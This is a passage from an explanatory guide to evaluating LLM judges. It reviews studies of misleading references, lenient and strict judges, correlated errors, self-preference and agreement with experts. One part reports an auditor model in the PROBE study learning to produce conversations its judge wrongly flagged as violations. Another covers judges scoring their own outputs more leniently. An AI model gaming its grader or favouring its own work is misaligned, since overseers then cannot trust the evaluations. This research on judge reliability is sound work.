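Researchers gave judges some references that were deliberately wrong and others that belonged to unrelated questions. The wrong references made judges reject many correct responses, but the unrelated ones did not, presumably because judges can detect that they are irrelevant. In some cases, judges did worse with a slightly wrong reference than with none.

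This suggests that outdated product documents can mislead a judge. If a company starts offering virtual tours and nobody updates the list, the judge will flag every correct reply about them. The old list still describes the right product and is otherwise mostly correct, so nothing in it looks suspicious.

The researchers also tested references that GPT-4o wrote and people then checked. The advantage of human-written references shrank, so the correctness of the reference mattered most. A team could therefore have a model draft its list of features from the product's documentation, as long as someone who knows the product checks it. Krumdick and colleagues regard this manual work as unavoidable.

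Judges did not always follow the wrong references. Most of the exceptions were reasoning errors, but sometimes a judge noticed the mistake in the reference, ignored it and graded the response correctly. Ignoring the reference can also lead to a wrong grade when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken.

### When the judge believes something else

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct answer with a false one. For example, one question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A "plausible swap" replaces Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. A "random swap" uses an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the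 dataset, in this case Joyce John II, who was not a footballer.

Each question then had two references and two candidate answers, with one of each naming Buffon and the other naming the replacement. The judge graded all four combinations. It was supposed to pass an answer that matched the reference and fail one that didn't, regardless of what it had learned about football in training.

The researchers report accuracy, which in this design is simply the average of the two rates used throughout this reference:

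accuracy = (good-output pass rate + catch rate) / 2

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the real references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Accuracy was near 50% because GPT-4o rejected most answers, not because it was guessing. It failed 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the swapped reference and passed only 14% of those that matched it.

Plausible swaps are closer to real products, where an unusual rule still makes sense. The next table shows the results of plausible swaps on SciQ for six of the 13 judges.

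| Judge | Good-output pass rate: real reference → swapped | Catch rate: real reference → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1% → 60.5% | 99.0% → 93.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% → 76.2% | 97.4% → 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% → 94.1% | 84.0% → 63.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100.0% → 97.3% | 69.4% → 40.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 100.0% → 97.2% | 98.3% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 98.9% → 96.4% |

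GPT-4o's errors were mostly false alarms, in which it rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 mostly passed answers that contradicted the reference but were true in the real world. Qwen 2.5 72B was already poor at catching wrong answers with the original references, and it missed more than half of them when the references were swapped.

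The drop was larger when the judge held a stronger conflicting belief. It almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose replacements that matched the judge's own mistaken belief, which shows that the judges could follow the instructions when the replacement didn't conflict with their beliefs. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, where a model is likely to have weaker beliefs.

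The researchers then tried to fix the problem in GPT-4o by changing the prompt. An explicit instruction to use only the reference reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random swaps, and from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Asking for reasoning before the verdict helped with plausible swaps but increased the drop for random ones to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

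Lee and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and that larger models do not overcome it. That is hard to accept because, in their own results, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. For plausible swaps on SciQ, accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B and by 19.1 with the ordinary version. Newer training methods apparently help, though adding parameters may not.

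The experiment is also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept only replacements that the judges treated as wrong, so every example contained a conflict. Some references were absurd, such as one that named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. It might be reasonable for a judge to reject such a reference as a data error. Overruling a bad reference was a sign of good judgment in the previous experiment, but here it always counts as an error because the researchers define a correct answer as one that matches the reference.

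### Products with unusual rules

A company's own rules fit that definition better than general knowledge does. For example, a landlord decides whether to charge a deposit, and its current policy is correct even if every other landlord has a different one.

Suppose a leasing company charges no security deposit, and the judge's reference includes this policy. In one reply, the assistant tells a tenant to expect a deposit of a month's rent. In another, it says there is no deposit. A judge that relies on its general knowledge over the reference might pass the false reply, because deposits are normal, and flag the correct one. If the team then used these verdicts to improve the assistant, they would be training it to describe typical rental terms instead of the company's own.

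The effect is probably weaker here than in the science questions. The judges deferred more readily where their beliefs were likely to be weak, and a model is unlikely to have a firm belief about this particular landlord, even if it expects landlords to charge deposits. The risk should be greater for a well-known company that has changed its rules, because the model may have learned the old ones. For example, a judge trained before Soundslice built its importer might not accept a feature list that includes it.

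A team can test this with the researchers' method. For each rule that differs from normal practice, someone writes one reply that follows the rule and one that follows normal practice, then runs the judge on both. If the judge passes the second reply, the reference is not influencing it enough. The failures in the SciQ table suggest checking both replies, because a judge such as GPT-4o would often have rejected both, correctly for the reply that follows normal practice and wrongly for the one that follows the rule.

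### Company records and written policies

The experiments with references used questions that have one correct answer. The most direct test for a product would run the same LLM judge on real conversations with and without the company's policies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) comes fairly close to this test, but it compared programs with fixed rules, not LLM judges.

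Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, built an imaginary organisation with 30 contacts and 40 documents. In one of their cases, an employee asks an AI agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with David Liu. The folder contains a file called Team Reference Sheet, which has pay guidance meant only for managers and human resources staff. Nothing the agent can see marks the file as restricted, so sharing it looks reasonable.

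There were 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones. Five models, from GPT-5.4 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. The small spread suggests that a stronger model does little better when the deciding facts are missing, much as we would expect from the argument about indistinguishable traces. But the models were carrying out requests, and a judge told to look for violations might have been more cautious in both the risky and the safe cases.

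Wu and Gong then compared two checkers on the models' 600 traces. One looked only at visible content and was 68.8% accurate. The other could also consult the organisation's records of who may see which document, and was 93.0% accurate. The records clearly mattered, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the checkers also worked in different ways. Wu and Gong designed the more accurate one with rules for each type of violation in their test, and they describe these conditions as favourable.

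An LLM judge would need such facts in a form it can use. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a test of chatbots that must follow several company policies at once, gives its judge two lists for each question, one of what the reply must do and one of what it must not do. These lists suit products better than a single reference answer because many different replies may be acceptable. They also let the judge fail a reply that is safe but refuses something the company permits.

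Experiments can vary the criteria a judge is given, just as they can vary the facts. *FrontierFinance* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge financial models with detailed rubrics by experts and, separately, with a rough scoring guide by someone who has no financial expertise. Using the same judge model separates the effect of the criteria from that of the model. But the rubrics and the guide differ in both detail and expertise, so the comparison can't show which of these a judge needs more.

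Judges that are given a policy can still reach bad verdicts. They can be too lenient even when they have the evidence, or far too strict. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how well AI agents comply with policies, compared an LLM judge with the consensus of human reviewers on 207 cases. The reviewers found violations in 20% of the cases and the judge in 77%. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations (90%), but it also wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 good outputs, passing only 44 (27%).

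About three out of every four of this judge's flags would waste a reviewer's time, even though its catch rate is higher than the 75% in the leasing example. *PROBE* covers four policies that leave room for interpretation, which may explain part of the disagreement. The comparison doesn't show how the judge would have done without the policies.

The same study used such a judge to train an auditor, a model that tries to get agents to break their rules. One rule requires an agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a record. During one training run, the judge reported more violations of this rule, rising from 133 to 302, but a simple program that checked the logs for changes made without confirmation found none of them. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the judge mistook for violations.

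## Experiments on judges that approve wrong answers

The compliance judge in *PROBE* flagged most of the good outputs it graded. Most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback about student programs erred in the other direction. They passed more than 96% of good outputs but typically caught fewer than 25% of bad ones, a pattern the researchers call "agreeableness bias".

### What the judges saw and what they missed

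Six models wrote comments on 366 faulty answers to 69 Python exercises. People labelled 5,520 of the comments valid and 453 invalid. Of the invalid comments, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. Each judge received the exercise, the student's program, the test results, a corrected program, and the comments. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare the two programs, and classify each comment with a short analysis.

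The prompt may have biased the judge toward approving comments. The model that wrote the comments also wrote the corrected program, but the prompt presented the program as a teaching assistant's fix. If the judge treated a bad fix as correct, that could have led it to accept bad comments about the fix. The worked example in the prompt also opens with a comment classified as valid. Measuring how much either detail mattered would require comparing different prompts.

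Suppose judges with these error rates graded 1,000 replies, 100 of which were failures. The table compares a typical judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the largest share of failures among the 14 judges and passed the smallest share of good outputs.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Good-output pass rate | 96% | 83.8% |
| Catch rate | 25% | 53.5% |
| Failures approved, out of 100 | 75 | about 46 |
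| False alarms, out of 900 | 36 | about 146 |
| Agreement with experts | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Share of replies flagged | 6.1% | 19.9% |

The typical judge approves three in four failures and still agrees with the experts about 89% of the time. Gemini catches twice as many failures, but its agreement rate is eight percentage points lower, so a team that picked the judge with the higher agreement rate would get the one that misses more failures. The true failure rate is 10%, and neither judge flags close to that share of answers.

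### Letting a few judges overrule the rest

Jain and colleagues then tried combining the judges to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. They scored each method by its largest error across the six models with human labels. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, estimating one model's share at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%. Although most of the judges were too lenient, this error came from rejecting too many comments.

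Under a majority vote, a comment passed if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid. The largest error fell only to 14.8 points, partly because judges failed to return a usable label 9.7% of the time, and a missing label had the same effect as a vote against the comment. The researchers recovered many of the missing labels by matching near-identical text and standardising the wording, which reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. But the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

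The researchers instead used a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid, so missing labels no longer counted against a comment. The catch rate rose to 30.9%, the good-output pass rate was 95.5%, and the largest error fell to 2.8 points (4.4 points on the unrepaired data). The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The error is only 2.8 points, even though the veto misses more than two thirds of the invalid comments, because the valid comments it wrongly flags largely offset the invalid ones it misses. At the study's overall failure rate of about 7.5%, 75 of every 1,000 comments would be invalid. The veto would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 42 valid ones. The total of 65 flags would be close to the true total of 75, but nearly two thirds of the flags would be wrong and 52 invalid comments would get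 through. A team could use this method to compare models, but it would be a poor way to stop bad answers from reaching customers.

### Correcting the total with human labels

The last remedy estimates the judges' errors directly. It starts from a table of 196 figures, which show the share of each of 14 models' comments that each of 14 judges passed. Each figure counts both valid comments and invalid ones that the judge passed by mistake. A program then searches for the 42 values that best reproduce the table: the share of each model's comments that are valid, and, for each judge, the share of invalid comments it catches and the share of valid comments it passes.

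The table alone is not enough to determine these values, because a judge that passes 95% of a model's comments may be grading a very good model or may be lenient towards a worse one. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The researchers added labelled comments from some of the models and penalised solutions that departed from the known values, with the heaviest penalty on wrong catch rates. The method did as well as the best vote with one labelled model, and the error was 1.2 points with five.

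Part of that improvement comes from the way error is measured. With no labelled models, the figure is the worst error across six models, but with five labelled, it is the error on the one remaining model. The labelled sets were also fairly large, at roughly 1,000 comments per model.

The method also assumes that a judge catches the same share of failures whichever model produced them, which the evidence on similar models gives reason to doubt. Even when the assumption holds, the correction improves only the total and doesn't identify which comments are wrong.

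### A judge that rejected right answers

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o also judged the answers against the agency's official answers. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers too, and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

| | People: wrong | People: right |
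|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| **Judge: right** | 0.9% | 61.2% |

People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong, and the judge caught 97% of those (27.1 of the 28.0 percentage points). It passed 85% of the answers that people marked right (61.2 of 72.0 points). Its overall agreement with people was therefore 88.3%, almost the same as the 88.9% of the typical judge in the earlier example, which caught only 25% of failures.

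Giving judges the official answer as a reference probably explains part of the difference. One question asked whether an energy storage system could share a water inlet with the sprinklers. GPT-4o cited the sprinkler standard and said it could, but the official answer cited a separate standard for energy storage and said it could not. A judge with the official answer only had to notice the contradiction. The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, which tested the same judges with and without correct references, also supports this explanation.

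But the official answers also seem to have led the judge to reject acceptable answers. Someone asked whether any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency pointed to one exemption that might apply and advised checking with the local fire station, while GPT-4o listed all eight exemptions in the standard. The researchers accepted the list, but the judge rejected it. The judge's prompt required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", which could lead the judge to penalise a correct answer that was organised differently.

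The two experiments also differ in other ways. A legal question often has one answer, while many comments on a program can be valid. GPT-4o got 28% of the legal questions wrong, compared with 7.5% invalid comments in the programming study, and some of its legal mistakes may have been easier to spot. The people grading the legal answers also used the official answers, which would tend to bring their verdicts closer to the judge's. Isolating the effect of the reference would require grading the same answers with and without it.

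Even when it had the official answer, the judge missed some details. One question was about inspecting a military building with no recorded approval date. The official answer referred the person to the Ministry of National Defense, but GPT-4o suggested the fire authorities, and the judge passed it. Chae and colleagues criticise GPT-4o's answer in one place for leaving out the ministry, but defend it in another as sound advice. The answer would be a failure in a product that has to refer people to the right office.

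### Answers that match the retrieved text and are still wrong

Live products rarely have an official answer to every question, but many assistants base their replies on passages retrieved from a company's documents. A judge can then assess groundedness, which is whether those passages support the reply. This differs from correctness, which is whether the reply is right.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated JAMN Bot, an assistant built at MacEwan University in Canada to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 was given the retrieved text and then scored the answers on the same scale.

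| | People's average | Judge's average | Kappa | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |

The judge and the people gave nearly equal average scores for groundedness, but they often disagreed about individual answers (kappa 0.400). On correctness, the judge gave higher scores than people did, and its agreement with them was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.144). People also found correctness harder to score, with an average kappa of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.87 for groundedness. Even so, they agreed with each other on correctness far more than the judge agreed with them.

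An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text but wrong because that text is incomplete. Suppose a leasing assistant retrieves a page with the line "Virtual tours are available every day" but not a later notice that the tours have ended. The reply "Yes, we offer virtual tours" is fully grounded in the page but false. A judge that sees only that page has no basis for marking the reply wrong.

A reply can also leave out something important. If a policy says that students must submit a form within two days, the reply "You need to submit a form" is grounded but could make a student miss the deadline. The judge has the evidence to catch this, but it has to look for what is missing as well as check what the reply says.

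Both problems could have affected JAMN Bot. The retriever failed to find the privacy policy that applied to two of the questions. But it found at least one relevant passage for 32 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer, so missing text is unlikely to explain most of the errors. On ten questions about postponing exams, people gave the answers a perfect average of 2.000 for groundedness but only 1.367 for correctness. The judge may also have had less information for scoring correctness. Farinas and colleagues wrote a correct answer to every question, but they don't mention giving these answers to the judge.

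The researchers repeated the test with an uncompressed version of the same model. The average correctness score given by people rose to 1.434, and their agreement with the judge (kappa) rose to 0.463. The judge's own scores rose much less, because it had scored the compressed version too high. A university that relied on this judge would therefore underestimate how much correctness it lost by running the cheaper, compressed model. The test had only 43 questions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

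### Why a second opinion adds less than expected

A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each of the 14 judges in the programming study had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed about 2% of them (0.75¹⁴). In fact, all 14 missed the same 26%, which no voting rule could have caught. With independent errors, the four-vote veto would have caught about 48% of the invalid comments and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the valid ones. It actually caught 31% and wrongly flagged 4.5%.

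Some of this overlap would occur even among unrelated judges, because some mistakes are harder to find than others. But models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

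Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to both people and models. But when Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with a judge's own, the judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer correct if it had chosen the same one.

A similar pattern appears when judges grade written answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without reference answers. They measured the similarity between a judge and a model by how often the two gave the same answers on a separate multiple-choice version, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average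 correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores from judges.

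Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses when its judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The number of independent votes the panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation a team adds, *n* stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

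The panel of nine judges was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if the judges had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the error correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on a separate test with definite answers, where the panel was 92.7% accurate, its nine votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

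Shared training is only one possible cause of correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports them even between LLM judges and a different type of judging model, and suggests that unstated grading conventions or overly literal reading could also be responsible. When judges approve an invented feature, the most likely cause is that none of them has the list of services, so even a unanimous verdict is not evidence that the feature exists.

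### When a model judges its own answers

A judge may be especially lenient when it grades output from the model it runs on, a bias called self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the output was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

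Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that favours its own answers may be right about them or may be bad at judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), separates these explanations. The researchers took questions that a judge answered incorrectly and asked it to compare its answer with a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just bad at judging, it should choose the other model's wrong answer about as often as its own.

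In one test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but subtracting how often it chose another model's wrong answer left only 6.5 points. Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to uncertain judging, on average across the experiments they repeated. The remaining self-preference was sometimes larger, as with Qwen 2.5 32B, which still favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points on a test of general helpfulness.

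Telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias its score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the author. Judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own work, whoever had produced it. A team can avoid this bias by leaving the model's name out of the prompt.

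In hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), Husain and Shankar say that using the same model for the application and the judge is usually fine. They argue that judging is a different task, and that what matters is how well the judge's verdicts match human labels on examples set aside for testing. The first argument is weaker, since Pombal's team found self-preference in the kind of narrow pass or fail judgment that Husain and Shankar recommend. The second is convincing, because the share of failures a judge catches on a good test set already includes the effect of any self-preference. The fire-safety judge caught 97% of the wrong answers even though GPT-4o had written them.

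This reassurance applies only to the model whose outputs the experts labelled. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 10% of replies, and a judge misses 20% of the first chatbot's failures but 30% of the second's because the judge and the second chatbot run on the same model. Ignoring false alarms, the judge would flag 8% of the first chatbot's replies and 7% of the second's, so the second would look better although the two are equally good. A team that switches to a new model therefore needs expert labels on that model's outputs before it relies on the judge's old catch rate.

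## Comparisons of judges with expert graders

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the best-known argument for LLM judges, which is that they agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Its results are accurate for preferences between chatbots' answers to general questions, which is what the paper measured. Later studies compared judges with dietitians, psychologists, lawyers and doctors, and their results vary much more.

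### Where the 80% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight areas, including writing, role play, maths and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. The researchers counted them as experts because most were graduate students. GPT-4 compared the same answers. The table gives the agreement on the first part of each question.

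| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the votes that went into GPT-4's score. Some of these were cases the researchers counted as ties because GPT-4's choice changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. The 85% therefore covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked one answer over the other.

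Agreement also depended on which models were compared. It was about 70% when two models were closely matched and almost 100% when one was far better. The six models included GPT-4 itself and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, so some of the choices were easy.

People who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. This may be because many of the human votes were careless or because GPT-4 argues persuasively even when it is wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

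The graders in this study had no private information. GPT-4 had roughly as much information about Hawaii as they did, and the grading didn't require knowing what a particular company sells. A grader's preference for an answer also doesn't show that the answer is correct. In a small test in the same paper, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings. When it first solved the problem separately and then used its solution as a reference, it accepted a wrong answer in only 3.

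### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet, on subjects such as allergies and managing a disease, and 25 about mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to questions in their own field. The dietitians had worked in their field for almost ten years on average, and the psychologists for about fifteen. The judge saw the question and both answers.

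The judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The drop from 85% may have causes other than the experts' specialised knowledge, because the two studies used different questions and answers and treated close calls differently. Szymanski and colleagues counted whichever answer the judge rated as more probable as its choice, so the judge could never declare a tie. They would therefore have counted many comparisons that the 85% figure leaves out. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need people without training to grade the same answers as the dietitians.

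The experts and the judge also answered narrower questions, such as which reply was clearer or more faithful to current nutritional guidelines. Agreement varied with the question.

### A law exam that the judge passed and the committee failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and its applicants must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments, and GPT-4o then graded them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis of the case.

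| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for use of the law (out of 30) | GPT-4o's score for use of the law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so GPT-4o approved all three failures. Three judgments on one case are too few to estimate how often it catches such failures, since a judge that catches half of them would miss three in a row one time in eight. But gaps of 51 to 77 points are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement between graders.

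Raising the pass mark would not make GPT-4o a useful judge here, although it would be enough for a judge that was consistently 50 points too generous. The committee placed the best and worst judgments 29 points apart, while GPT-4o placed them 5 points apart and ranked a different one first.

The committee and GPT-4o gave similar scores to GPT-4.1 and Claude for language and style, which counted for 10 points, but they disagreed about the substance. The committee found provisions that did not apply to the case and some that did not exist, such as an Article 514(4) of the procurement law. Citing a nonexistent article is comparable to inventing a feature, and one of GPT-4o's criteria was whether the judgment used existing and applicable laws.

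Karp and colleagues don't mention giving GPT-4o the text of the law, so it may have had no way to check whether an article existed. But it could have compared the models' reasoning with the correct analysis, and it still gave all three almost full marks for their use of the law. The missing legal text may therefore explain part of why the marks were so high, but probably not all of it. The committee members also thought at first glance that GPT-4.1's text looked like a real judgment, but they changed their minds on closer reading.

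According to the paper, the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, but faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. These comments contradict each other, so either the committee or the paper made a mistake, though the scores are so far apart that it hardly matters.

In the fire-safety study by Chae, Yeom and colleagues, GPT-4o also had official answers, and it graded too strictly. A team therefore can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction on a new task, even with the same model and a reference both times.

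### Judging evidence from human-rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A lawyer and two computer programs each marked the passages in every case that supported this outcome, producing 30 sets of passages. A second lawyer read each set without the rest of the case and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one. Three open-weight models judged the same 30 sets.

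Some of the judging should have been easy, because the programs often picked out scraps of text such as "000 . 8 . on 28". The second lawyer rejected 16 of the programs' 20 sets on both criteria. Yet the judges' agreement with the lawyer ranged from a kappa of −0.23, which is worse than chance, to 0.40.

The best result, from Llama 3.1 70B, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71. With 30 items, the data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement to quite good agreement. The study also tried to improve the judges by showing them four of the lawyer's verdicts with explanations. Gemma's scores rose and Llama's fell, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether either change was real.

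We also don't know how often another lawyer would have agreed with this one. Four legal experts needed twelve practice cases to settle the grading guidelines, which suggests that "sufficient" is hard to define. The three judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current models. The study still shows why a kappa from a small test needs a confidence interval.

### Medical tasks where judges come close to experts

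Results from the medical literature are more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and compares agreement rates from 13 of them. The median rate is 83%, though the paper's examples suggest that agreement depends heavily on the task.

| What the judge graded | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines (four models combined) | 96% |
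| Adequacy and safety of answers about lung cancer (three models combined) | 90% |
| Single statements from summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Replies in mental-health counselling | 73% |
| Matches between medical terms, with four possible labels | 66% |

The third row is the closest to checking a product's features. Chung and colleagues split each summary into separate statements, 13,290 in all, and the judge compared these with the patient's records. A leasing judge does much the same when it checks each service a reply mentions against a list, though the list is far shorter than a patient's records.

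Counselling replies are harder to grade because experts must weigh tone and tact as well as facts. Agreement in the last row is not necessarily worse than in the row above, since graders with four labels agree by chance less often than graders with two.

Kappa values from ten of the studies range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The review could compare only a minority of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more willing to publish a figure when their judge does well. Still, several of these judges agree closely with the experts who checked them.

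A judge can agree closely with human graders on ordinary material and still miss errors. In one task in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human graders, but its kappa was 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of correct and incorrect items. Still, a product team wants its judge to catch answers with one false detail, and the team could not have predicted the lower agreement from the kappa on unaltered concepts.

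The review also separates agreement from correlation, which measures whether a judge and an expert put answers in a similar order. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the expert does has a perfect correlation with the expert but never gives the same score. Thirteen studies reported correlations between 0.40 and 0.94. A high correlation supports using the judge to rank versions of a product, but is little evidence that its pass mark is in the right place.

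### How agreement among experts limits a judge's score

Experts make mistakes and disagree, so even a perfect judge will not agree with them all the time. How much this matters can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose every reply is either good or bad, each expert gives the correct verdict with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

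agreement between experts = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If each expert is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of replies. For a judge that is right with probability *j*, the agreement with one expert is

agreement with the judge = *ja* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *a*)

A judge as good as the experts would agree with an expert 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree only 90% of the time, because it would disagree whenever the expert was wrong. A judge that scores 85% could therefore be better than the experts. This is one possible explanation for the first results in this section, where GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

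The other reading is that the mistakes were not independent. If people and GPT-4 both favour longer or more confident answers, they will agree more without either being more accurate. This is clearest when the graders don't know the product. Someone who has never worked with the apartment building and a judge without a list of its services may both pass every response that promises a virtual tour, agreeing completely even though the building doesn't offer one.

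Errors in expert labels distort a judge's measured catch rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are real failures. An expert finds all 50 but also mistakenly marks 2% of the 950 good replies as failures, which adds 19 false labels. A perfect judge would flag only the 50 real failures, so its measured catch rate would be 50 out of 69, or 72%, even though the expert labeled 98% of the replies correctly.

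Before concluding that the judge is wrong, a team can ask a second expert to review the replies on which the judge and the first expert disagree. The second expert should also review some replies on which they agreed, because checking only disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it. It helps if the second expert doesn't know which verdict was the judge's. A support desk's existing labels can also be wrong, so they need the same check.

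A judge's score also depends on the reference standard. The medical judge's score fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when it had to match most of the experts instead of at least one. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used and how much the experts agreed with each other.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

So far each reply has had one correct verdict, even if experts sometimes missed it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where this isn't true. A grader may think "pass" and "fail" are both reasonable but have to choose one because the form doesn't allow both. The label then records the choice but not the grader's doubt.

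This can make the worse of two judges look better. For example, 40 of 200 replies might be borderline. The experts would consider either verdict reasonable on these 40, but pass all of them when forced to choose.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
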